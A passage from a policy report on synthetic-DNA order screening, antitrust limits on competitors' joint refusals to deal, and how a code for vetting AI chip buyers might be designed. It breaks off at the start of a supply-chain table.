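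In November 2009 GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its Harmonized Screening Protocol was close to the German code and kept that code's use of human experts. The five founders claimed to make 80% of all synthesised genes, and GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, repeated the figure. The consortium had 23 members by 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says it has "the majority" of world capacity, which could mean 80% or 51%, so its share may have fallen as the market grew.

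### What members check

Suppliers first check the order, using software to compare its sequence with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and at least one large public database. The founding announcement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, applies this check to the complete sequence of every gene order. If the software finds a worrying match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, look further into the customer or refuse.

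The second check is on the customer, who must give an institution, a shipping address and contact details. The supplier checks the customer's name against national databases. If the order includes DNA from a regulated pathogen, the supplier also verifies the customer independently and asks about the intended use. Since 2017 members have promised to sell such DNA only to genuine research laboratories. Under the 2024 version of the protocol, they may sell it to a reseller only if the reseller identifies the final users and shows that they comply. This reduces the risk of diversion, in which a product moves from its declared buyer to a forbidden one.

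Members keep their screening records for at least eight years, which is also the time limit for prosecuting illegal possession of biological agents in the United States. They refuse orders they cannot clear and report suspicious ones to the authorities.

The consortium verifies its members' work less than the minerals scheme does. A supplier has to show that it can screen before it joins, but EBRC found that members never have to take another test. Most smelters on the conformant list need a new audit every year.

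Members also share less of the work. They have a common pathogen database, but each vets its own customers, so twenty suppliers may all verify the same university. When the US government was drafting its first guidance in 2010, some commenters suggested a list of approved customers. Officials rejected the idea as impractical because suppliers would have had to share their customer lists and update them constantly. They also declined to give refused customers a right of appeal, since companies already turn down orders for many reasons.

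### Screening costs when DNA gets cheaper

SecureDNA, which began as a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) both offer free screening software. Paying experts to investigate matches, many of which are false alarms, costs more.

The best evidence on this cost concerns its share of the price rather than the amount per order. To see how the two are related, suppose one order in 50 is flagged and an expert spends two hours on it at $75 an hour. That is $150 for every 50 orders, or $3 each. If the average order sells for $300, screening costs 1% of the price. If competition and better technology cut the price to $30, the same $3 is 10%, which could be the supplier's whole profit. Respondents to a US government consultation in 2020 described this trend for short strands of DNA. They said that synthesis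 had become steadily cheaper while experts had not, so screening had risen markedly as a share of the total cost.

Refusing orders costs far less than checking customers. If the supplier in the example receives 100,000 orders a year at $30 each, it spends $300,000 on checks and loses $300 in sales by turning away ten suspicious customers. In the two-supplier game at the start, the lost sale was the larger cost because a single order was worth $100 million.

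Suppliers outside the consortium can avoid the cost of checking. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, argue that these suppliers can therefore offer lower prices and faster delivery. Some of these researchers work for IBBIS and SecureDNA, which promote screening. But according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House similarly acknowledges in the preamble to its new policy that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. It is unclear how much business the responsible firms lose.

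Many suppliers are potential free riders. IBBIS has mapped more than 700 suppliers worldwide and found public evidence of screening at only 69. Others may screen without advertising it, and the 69 probably include many of the biggest. Still, researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS that the suppliers they used did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules.

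### Do members stop the orders they should?

In a test published in 2024, researchers placed orders that they thought suppliers should have stopped. Zakaria and colleagues report that 36 of 38 suppliers filled them, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members (92%) and, by subtraction, 24 of the 25 non-members (96%). With so few companies, this difference is not evidence that members screen better.

The IGSC called the study misleading. It said that the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the orders and the customers correctly. The objection is reasonable, because a supplier may rightly sell to a known laboratory what it would refuse to a stranger. Regular tests by the consortium itself would help settle the matter. One of its working groups recommended a standard set of test sequences in 2024, but the body that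 took over the work had not issued one by June 2026.

Another team, which included Microsoft and two DNA suppliers, tested the screening software and reported in October 2025 that some tools had missed dangerous orders. After a patch, the tools missed 3% of them. The tools can evidently improve quickly when someone looks for their faults.

### Why suppliers want a law

Several large DNA suppliers have asked for compulsory checks, which companies usually resist. The US companies Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed bills to require screening. In June 2026, leaders of US DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), as reported by GEN).

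A law would make every supplier pay the $3 in the example, so the firms that already pay it would no longer be at a disadvantage. It would also protect suppliers from one another's mistakes. Epstein and colleagues write that everyone in the industry knows a disaster involving synthetic DNA would damage the whole market, much as Bhopal damaged every chemical company. A supplier that follows an official standard also has a better defence if a customer turns out to be dangerous.

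The big suppliers also have a self-interested reason, because they can afford compliance more easily than small competitors. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that regulation could entrench the big suppliers. Free tools and public technical standards would reduce this risk, since a new firm would not have to build its own system.

### From guidance to a condition on research money

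The idea of using government funding to support screening is almost as old as the industry's own efforts. In December 2006 a US advisory board recommended that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen. The government instead published voluntary guidance in 2010, which some suppliers considered weaker than their existing practices. A 2015 review found that most suppliers followed the guidance, but that a funding condition would give them a much stronger incentive.

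The government revised the guidance in 2023 and made it a condition of funding in 2024. Under the 2024 framework, researchers with federal life-science grants would have to buy from suppliers that declared their own compliance. Some suppliers did so. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, is a short public statement that the company complies and will update the statement if anything changes. No agency had a way to verify such statements.

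The first stage of the framework was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took 18 months, and in the meantime some researchers did not know which rules applied.

The replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, is much stricter. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from "Adherent Suppliers", which the health department will list publicly. To qualify, a supplier must send all but very short orders through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also run know-your-customer checks, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes this as a move away from self-attestation.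 NIST will also test the screening services and suppliers, whereas the IGSC does not test members after they join.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines will have to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

### How a purchasing condition rewards screening

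Suppose a supplier has sales of $50 million a year and a profit margin of 30%, and qualifying for the government's list would cost it $2 million a year. If researchers with federal grants account for 40% of its sales, staying off the list would lose it $6 million of profit a year, so it should qualify. If they account for only 5%, it would lose just $750,000, so it should stay off. It would break even if they accounted for about 13% of sales.

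Unlike a delisted smelter, a DNA supplier off the government's list cannot win back federally funded customers by cutting its price. Each supplier can decide whether to qualify without promising its rivals anything or knowing which buyers they refuse. If one rival decides not to qualify, the others gain its federally funded customers. In the two-supplier game, by contrast, a firm that refused a buyer was worse off when its rival sold to that buyer.

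Most of the penalties fall on the buyers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise what their laboratories buy.

The condition does not cover every buyer. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and cite an estimate that the federal government funds 75% of US life-science research. If federal money also paid for 75% of US DNA purchases, the condition would cover 23–30% of world demand. The true share is probably lower, because drug companies are among the biggest customers and mostly spend their own money. Private funding also supports some of the riskier work. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts the share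 of US research on human pathogens that is not federally funded at about 25%.

Terrorists are also unlikely to hold federal grants, so the policy will improve security mainly if suppliers apply the same checks to their other customers. Many may do so, since they will already have the system, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to change. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's part depends on its budget.

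Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening to privately funded buyers. Mehta and Hopkins argue that a US law could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to Americans. Some of these suppliers are already interested in American customers. BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two large Chinese suppliers, belong to the IGSC although China has no national screening policy.

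The UK published screening guidance in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would require screening by every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms.

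In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want to keep dangerous buyers from working out which suppliers are lax. A public list of approved suppliers makes that harder, but grant holders who are required to buy from approved suppliers can hardly comply without one.

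### How far the comparison with chips goes

The AI chip and synthetic DNA industries are similar in several ways. In both, a few large companies supply much of the market, most customers are legitimate, and some demand comes from countries where the supplier's government has little power to investigate. Resellers can also hide the final user.

AI chip orders are much larger than DNA orders. A $20,000 check on a buyer would be trivial beside a chip order that brings in $100 million, so the cost of checking, which is the DNA suppliers' main complaint, would hardly matter. But a DNA supplier loses very little revenue when it refuses a suspicious customer, so its willingness to do so is weak evidence that a chip supplier would refuse a large one.

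New competitors are a bigger problem for DNA suppliers than for AI chip suppliers. Hundreds of companies already make DNA, and benchtop machines let customers make their own. Only a handful of firms supply advanced AI chips, so a code could cover most of the market with only a few members. Requiring government-funded buyers to use suppliers that follow the code might be harder to transfer to chips, since its effect depends on how much of the demand governments pay for.

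## Competition law and the end of the net-zero alliances

The banks behind the Equator Principles were careful not to agree on whom to refuse. Other financial companies made bolder joint promises in 2021, when insurers and banks formed two alliances under the UN's environment programme. Members promised that the businesses they insured or financed would reach net zero by 2050, meaning that removals of greenhouse gases would balance any remaining emissions. By October 2025 both alliances had closed. US politicians had accused them of breaking antitrust (competition) law, but no court had ruled on the accusation.

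### A promise about customers

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance had about 30 members, who committed to bring the emissions of everything they insured to net zero, according to JD Supra. An insurer can do this by helping its customers pollute less or by dropping the worst polluters. The alliance's critics attacked the dropping of customers, which resembles a chip supplier's refusal to sell to a risky buyer.

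On 16 May 2023 the attorneys general of 23 states wrote to the insurers asking for documents (Utah Attorney General, 2023). The attorneys general said the alliance might be an "illegal boycott" of carbon-intensive industries, according to S&P Global. A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with a particular firm or class of firms.

That September, state officials made a similar argument in a letter to an alliance of accountants and other service providers, published by the Utah Attorney General (2023). The alliance included the four biggest accounting firms, which together had about three-quarters of their market. The officials argued that joint commitments by competitors with so much market power might be illegal restraints of trade. Members of Congress also took up the issue, and in June 2024 Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee called investors' climate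 groups a "climate cartel".

The umbrella body for the alliances replied that it had a robust antitrust compliance programme. Such programmes keep competitors from discussing prices or customers, but they don't address the complaint that the shared commitment itself restrains competition.

### The order of the exits

The first insurers left the alliance before the states sent their letter. Munich Re announced its exit on 31 March 2023, and its chief executive blamed "material antitrust risks" (Insurance Journal (2023)). Zurich and Hannover Re followed within weeks. Swiss Re left in the week after the letter without giving a reason, and Allianz, Axa, Aviva and Scor also quit. Only 11 of the 30 members remained at the last count, according to Insurance Insider's *FIT for purpose*. *Global Insurers' Climate Alliance Relaunches After Member Exodus* (Jessop (2024)) reports that the UN programme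 replaced the alliance in April 2024 with a discussion forum that had weaker membership requirements.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lasted longer and had nearly 150 members at its peak. Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America left in December 2024, Morgan Stanley on 2 January 2025 and JPMorgan a few days later. None gave an official reason. Texas had been reviewing four of the six for allegedly boycotting oil and gas companies, which state law forbids, and its attorney general announced the end of the reviews within hours of JPMorgan's exit (GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*).

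Canada's six largest banks left later that January. In April the alliance stopped requiring members to aim strictly for a 1.5°C limit on warming, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left over the summer. In October the remaining members voted to close the alliance immediately and keep its guidance online for any bank to use, according to ESG Dive (2025). A third group, for asset managers, had suspended its activities in January after BlackRock quit.

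Munich Re said it left because of antitrust risk. The banks' motives are harder to establish, because they left just before Donald Trump's inauguration, when membership was also a political liability. They gave up little by leaving, since all six US banks said they were keeping their own climate targets, much as the four that left the Equator Principles in 2024 kept their in-house policies.

The threat of a lawsuit can drive members out of a voluntary group even if they expect to win in court. Suppose membership is worth $10 million a year to a bank, and the bank sees a 2% chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost it $1 billion in fees, damages and lost state business. The expected cost is $20 million a year, so the bank should leave.

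### Texas v. BlackRock

The closest thing to a court test is a lawsuit against investors. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest US asset managers, and two more states joined later. The three firms hold large stakes in competing coal companies. The states allege that the firms used those stakes together to make the companies produce less coal, and that this raised its price.

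On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the claims proceed. A judge must assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he ruled only that they would be enough if the states proved them. Competitors may lawfully act alike if they haven't agreed to, so a plaintiff needs additional signs of an agreement. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, Kernodle saw parallel conduct in the defendants' joining a climate group in the same period, and treated a "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as one of the additional signs. Chip suppliers that joined a safety code in the same year, citing fear of the same disaster, would give a plaintiff similar grounds for alleging an agreement.

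The asset managers deny coordinating. They also say that joining the groups did not commit them to any policy and that coal output rose in the years at issue (Insurance Journal, *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million*, 2026).

Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5 million and promised that for five years it would not urge companies to cut carbon emissions or threaten to sell their shares to influence them. It also agreed to stay out of any organisation that requires climate commitments from its members. BlackRock and State Street are contesting the case. In March they asked for judgment on part of the claims, and in May they filed their reply brief (MLex's *BlackRock, State Street file reply for judgment against US states' antitrust claims* (2026)). By then the states had won a favourable preliminary ruling, but no court had decided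 whether the three firms had agreed on anything.

### Four truck makers and the state of California

In July 2023, the four companies that make about 99% of America's heavy-duty trucks signed the Clean Truck Partnership, an agreement with California's air regulator to follow the state's emissions rules, with some modifications. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice, investigated the agreement and closed the case in August 2025. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) makes no finding on whether the companies broke the law.

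Two doctrines might have protected the truck makers. Private firms have "state-action" immunity when they carry out a policy that a state has clearly laid down and actively supervises. Competitors may also lobby the government together. The FTC raised three objections to applying either doctrine here:

- All the main competitors had signed one document, so one truck maker might try to enforce the limits against another.
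- They had promised to comply even if a court decided that California had no authority to impose the rules. FTC staff called this the "Dead Hand Provision".
- California's elected politicians had no obvious way to change the terms.

The second objection already mattered in practice, because in June 2025 Congress and the president had cancelled the federal permission the rules depended on. The truck makers sued that August to get out of the partnership (FreightWaves' *Clean Truck Partnership takes another blow with FTC deal*). That same week, they promised the FTC that they would never enforce it against each other or sign another agreement with its most troubling features.

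The market for AI chips is also highly concentrated, so a code that suppliers signed with a state government could meet the same objections. It would be safer if the state wrote and enforced the rule itself, and if the suppliers' duty to follow it ended when the rule did.

### Two tests for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains someone, so courts have read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. A supplier that refuses a buyer on its own initiative generally does not violate section 1, because the section requires an agreement.

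Courts treat some agreements among competitors as illegal per se, condemning them without measuring the harm or considering justifications. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits. Defendants often win under this rule, but a full case can take years.

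The federal agencies, state attorneys general and injured companies can all sue, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. A private plaintiff that wins collects three times its loss, so a refused buyer that proves it lost $200 million can recover $600 million. It may collect the whole sum from one supplier. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that a defendant that pays the whole sum cannot make the other participants pay their share.

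### What the Supreme Court has held about refusals

The closest precedent for a buyer code is the case against the Fashion Originators' Guild. In the 1930s its members designed expensive women's clothes that cheaper manufacturers copied, and they agreed not to sell to shops that stocked the copies. The guild sent inspectors into shops, heard appeals in its own tribunal and fined members that broke the rules. Its members sold more than 60% of the dresses in the top price range, and about 12,000 retailers had promised to cooperate.

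The Fashion Originators' Guild had a well-designed supplier code, with audits and penalties that Responsible Care lacked. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled the code illegal and compared the guild to an "extra-governmental agency". The guild argued that copying dress designs was itself unlawful, but the justices held that this would not have justified a private boycott. Chip suppliers could therefore break competition law by jointly refusing buyers, even if every buyer they refused was a criminal.

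The Court has since narrowed the automatic ban. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) concerned a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops that had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court applied the rule of reason because a cooperative needs membership rules, and the expelled shop had not shown that this one had market power or exclusive control of something its rivals needed. A year later, in a case about dentists, the Court said that the per se ban had mostly been limited to powerful firms that boycott customers or suppliers to keep them from dealing with a competitor.

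This gives chip suppliers a reasonable argument. The guild punished shops for buying from its rivals, whereas suppliers following a safety code would refuse buyers because of what they might do with the chips. But the suppliers have market power and control something that AI companies need. Some large buyers also design their own chips, and if refused, they could claim that the code was meant to weaken a competitor.

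Even if the code escaped the per se rule, suppliers could not defend it by saying that it prevents disasters. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Under the rule of reason, courts weigh only effects on competition, and the justices left it to Congress to decide whether an industry needs an exception for safety.

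Suppliers would therefore have to show that vetting helps the market work, for instance by exposing buyers who lie about who they are. An older case supports this. Cement makers in the 1920s sold to builders at a price guaranteed for a particular job, and some builders ordered the cement for one job from several makers and kept the surplus when prices rose. The makers exchanged details of these contracts to catch such builders, and also shared lists of customers with overdue bills. In 1925 the Supreme Court found both exchanges lawful because each firm still decided for itself how to treat a customer.

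Fair procedure matters most where a statute gives an industry power over its members. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone and teletype lines to a Texas securities dealer without telling him why. Federal law required the exchange to regulate its members, and the Court accepted that this duty could sometimes excuse a collective refusal to deal, but not one made without notice or a hearing. Congress could give a chip industry body similar powers, but the body would then need to give buyers a hearing before refusing them.

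Companies can also use standards to shut out competitors. *Allied Tube* (1988) arose from a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in a private fire-safety code. Many states and cities would have permitted the pipes once the code did. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Court held that the right to lobby the government did not protect the steel-pipe makers. It also said that private safety standards can benefit competition if experts judge on the merits and the procedure keeps out people with a stake in the result. A chip code should therefore not let suppliers alone decide which buyers are too risky.

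### Europe's conditions for a shared standard

The European Commission gives companies more specific guidance. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a safe harbour for sustainability standards. A standard is unlikely to raise concerns if it meets all six conditions:

1. The process for writing it is transparent, and every interested competitor can take part.
2. It imposes no obligation, direct or indirect, on companies that don't want to join.
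3. Members may bind themselves to the standard, but each remains free to do more.
4. Members exchange only the sensitive commercial information that the standard makes necessary.
5. Companies that want to adopt it later have access on the same terms.
6. Either it causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or its members together have no more than 20% of any market it affects.

Nvidia alone has far more than 20% of the market for AI chips, so a code that included it would have to satisfy the price-and-quality half of the sixth condition. That may be possible, because checks cost little compared with a large chip order. The second condition would prevent members from pressuring outsiders as the Kimberley Process does. The fourth would keep order sizes and prices out of a shared file on buyers.

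The safe harbour may not apply. The Commission's examples of sustainability include climate, pollution and human rights, and it wrote the guidelines mainly with the production of goods in mind, so vetting customers for cyberattack risk fits them awkwardly. A standard outside the safe harbour is not automatically illegal, because its members can still argue that its benefits outweigh the harm, that the restriction is indispensable, that consumers get a fair share of the benefits and that enough competition remains.

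European law is somewhat more open than American law to counting benefits to society in general. The Commission will count them if the people who enjoy them largely overlap with the consumers in the affected market. But a code for vetting buyers of AI chips mostly protects the public, not the few companies that buy the chips.

### Three ways to write a code for chip buyers

The table shows how US courts would probably treat three versions of a chip suppliers' code. The outcome of a real case would depend on its details.

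| Version | Likely test | Main danger | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared facts, separate decisions | Rule of reason | Identical refusals that look coordinated | Cement makers (1925) |
| Common standard that each firm applies | Rule of reason | A promise to refuse, hidden in the standard | Allied Tube (1988) |
| Agreement not to sell to those who fail | Possibly per se | Criminal charges, triple damages | Fashion Originators' Guild (1941) |

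In the first version, an independent body checks who owns a buyer, where the chips will go and whether chips delivered earlier are still where they were sent. It sends the same file of findings to any supplier the buyer approaches, and each supplier makes its own decision. The file contains facts such as "the registered address is an empty office", without a grade or a recommendation. The body doesn't tell suppliers what the buyer ordered from other suppliers or which ones refused it.

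This is the safest version because the suppliers agree on nothing except how to collect information. But if five suppliers turn down the same buyer in the same month, the buyer may still claim that they coordinated. In *Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone is not enough for such a claim, but, as the BlackRock ruling shows, a judge may require little more at the start of a case. Each supplier should therefore record its own reasons for a refusal before it can learn what the others did.

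A common standard goes further by stating what a buyer must prove, for example that it has named its final users and allows inspections. Courts will probably accept such a standard if it is open and objective and each firm can depart from it. The Equator Principles work this way, allowing "justified deviations" and leaving each bank to make its own lending decisions. The more firmly suppliers promise each other to apply the standard, the closer they come to jointly refusing to sell, because the promise commits them to turning away any buyer who fails.

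The third version makes that promise openly. Only this version directly addresses the prisoner's dilemma between suppliers, since the other two let any firm read a worrying file and sell anyway. It also has most of the features that Carbonell's thesis on the Equator Principles listed as suspicious: market power, compulsion and penalties. The suppliers might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but they would be taking a large risk on an argument that has not been tested for safety codes. Under *Professional Engineers*, they also could not justify the agreement by citing the danger to the public.

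AI laboratories face a similar choice when they consider jointly pausing development of a dangerous model. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees little antitrust risk in a truly voluntary pause and considerable risk in a contract to pause. In an intermediate scheme, every laboratory hires the same auditor and promises to stop if the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed its tests. Felstead thinks this could still count as a joint limit on output, although an independent auditor with objective tests would help the defence. A chip code that automatically obliged every supplier to refuse a buyer who failed a check would be in much the same legal position.

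### Ways to get permission first

Suppliers could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that AI laboratories have avoided the procedure because the last answer would leave them worse off. Even in a favourable letter, the department states only its present intention, which doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the state attorneys general who pursued the insurers. A letter might still be enough reassurance for the first version of the code.

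Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It allows the government to organise voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and a company that acts within such an agreement has a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Officials must first find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The agreements expire after five years unless officials renew them. Such an agreement could cover even a joint refusal to sell, but the suppliers cannot start one without the government, and the antitrust defence does not extend to anything they do outside the agreed plan.

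The Export Trading Company Act of 1982 lets the Commerce Department certify joint conduct in export trade if the Justice Department agrees. The conduct must not substantially reduce competition in the United States or restrain a competitor's exports. A certificate rules out triple damages for the conduct it covers, though an injured company can still sue for its actual loss and foreign authorities can ignore the certificate. It covers only exports, so it would not protect suppliers that jointly refuse a front company ordering chips for a data centre in Texas. Congress passed the law to increase exports, so officials may be reluctant to certify an agreement to refuse them.

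The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to registered joint ventures and to organisations that develop standards. Those that notify the government in time are also liable only for actual damages, so the $600 million in the earlier example would fall to $200 million. The protection for standards bodies does not extend to the companies that take part. For joint ventures, the act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products. It might therefore help a venture that develops ways to verify buyers, but not an agreement about which buyers to serve.

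A government mandate is the most secure protection. If the law forbids a sale, suppliers that all refuse it are obeying the law, and none loses the order to a law-abiding rival. But suppliers that agreed among themselves to go further than the mandate requires would again be subject to section 1. The truck makers' experience also suggests that a contract with a regulator gives much weaker protection than a rule.

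### New exemptions for AI safety

In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The law stayed the same, but companies lost the agencies' account of how they would analyse a joint project. The guidelines had described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge, such as those whose members had no more than 20% of the market. The leading chip suppliers would not have qualified, but they could have relied on another passage, in which the agencies promised to apply the rule of reason to restrictions that were reasonably necessary for a productive joint project.

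Felstead argues that most joint safety work by AI laboratories would probably survive a lawsuit, but that uncertainty deters the laboratories from attempting it. Felstead proposes, among other measures, that the agencies write new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research. Felstead thinks they might be willing, because the two FTC members who opposed the withdrawal of the earlier guidelines were later in the majority. The Justice Department could also invite laboratories to ask for business review letters. Both steps would be quick, but a later administration could reverse them.

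Two further proposals would require Congress to pass legislation. One would amend the research act to allow joint pauses in development in response to specific dangers, through a transparent process with a time limit and review. The other would copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute drafted a bill of this kind in May 2025, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which would cover information and assistance that help prevent or reduce risks from advanced AI models.

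Felstead wrote these proposals for laboratories, and they would need changes to cover chip suppliers. The information bill could cover a warning that a buyer has used a false identity, if the risk from that buyer counts as a "frontier model risk". Sharing the warning would then be lawful, but an agreement to act on it might still be unlawful. The amendment on pauses is a closer model for joint refusals, because it would permit a restriction on output for a narrow, stated reason.

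### The risk of protecting the leaders

Critics of antitrust exemptions have a strong general case. In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had set up to review the law, advised legislators to grant immunities rarely. It observed that the benefits usually go to a small group of companies while consumers in general bear the cost. The AI industry is already concentrated, as Felstead acknowledges, and the Justice Department was investigating Nvidia in 2024 after complaints from rivals.

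A vetting code could make this concentration worse, even if everyone meant well. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.01% of sales for a supplier that sells $100 billion of chips, and 10% for a new one that sells $100 million. The code would also affect buyers unequally. A large cloud company can easily document its owners and customers, while a two-year-old firm with foreign investors might fail the same check even if it had done nothing wrong. Suppliers might also learn from the shared files which customers their rivals were about to win.

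De Beers's deal with its rival Alrosa is a warning against loosely worded exemptions. If Congress or the Commission had exempted "the diamond industry's work against conflict stones", the deal might have been harder to attack.

The objection is weaker against sharing facts about buyers than against jointly refusing to sell to them. An independent body can verify a buyer's identity without telling any supplier what its rivals sell, and a single shared check may help small suppliers most, since they can least afford to run their own. Under the Law Reform Institute's draft, the agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise allow. To allow joint refusals, legislators would also need to give refused buyers a right of appeal to a public regulator and set an expiry date for the exemption, so that Congress has to reconsider its effects on competition.

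## AI chip suppliers and how they vet buyers today

Very few companies would have to sign a code for vetting AI chip buyers. At the end of 2025, four American firms, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, supplied nearly all the world's new AI computing power. Export law already requires them to vet foreign customers, and in November 2026 Nvidia tightened its own checks while senators were asking how its chips reached China. These checks cover who receives the chips and where they end up much more than what legitimate buyers do with them.

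### The firms that could sign

Analysts compare AI chip suppliers by computing power rather than by number of chips, because a new chip may do the work of several old ones. They use each chip's peak speed to work out how many H100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, it is equivalent to. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total. Google followed with 976,000 (22%), AMD with 226,000 (5%), Amazon with 221,000 (5%) and China's Huawei with 132,000 (3%).

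Such figures are rough because most suppliers do not publish their chip sales. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks them, estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue and warns of significant uncertainty. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* put Nvidia's share at about three-fifths. Higher estimates usually cover only GPUs, the general-purpose AI chips that Nvidia and AMD sell. For example, OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites a share of over 80% for 2025, which excludes the custom chips that Google and Amazon design.

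Custom chips used to matter less for a code about buyers, because their designers mostly kept them in their own data centres and rented out the computing power. They could therefore cut off a bad customer, which a company usually cannot do once it has sold the chips. Google has now begun to sell its custom chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI (2026) noted in April that Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, planned to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic. In October OpenAI said it would buy TPUs too, and Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Google and Broadcom therefore both belong on the list of possible members.

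AMD's share is small, but a code without it would have a serious gap, because AMD is an obvious place for a buyer to go after Nvidia has refused it. Switching takes some work, since most AI software is written for Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, but some customers have done it. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that smaller rivals were winning over Nvidia customers even before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned in November.

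Huawei would almost certainly stay outside an industry code. The OECD paper cites an estimate that Huawei had 28% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, against Nvidia's 54%. Epoch AI attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad. For now, Huawei could undercut a code mainly inside China, where US law already limits what American firms may sell. Huawei would become a much bigger problem if it had chips to spare for export.

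The buyers are concentrated as well. Epoch AI estimates that five "hyperscalers", the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Suppliers can easily establish who these companies are. Some "neoclouds", younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips, are harder to vet. In the quarter that Nvidia reported in November 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, while neoclouds and AI laboratories bought $47.5 billion, or 44% of the combined total, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026).

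Google and Amazon design chips that compete with Nvidia's and also run clouds that use many Nvidia chips. If they joined a code, they would help write the standard that they and their cloud rivals had to meet as buyers. The Supreme Court warned against this kind of interest in a standard when it ruled on the steel-pipe makers.

### Few firms see the final buyer

The chip designers depend on suppliers in even more concentrated markets. The table shows the supply chain from the makers of chip-printing machines to chip resellers.

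| Stage | Main firms | Concentration | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
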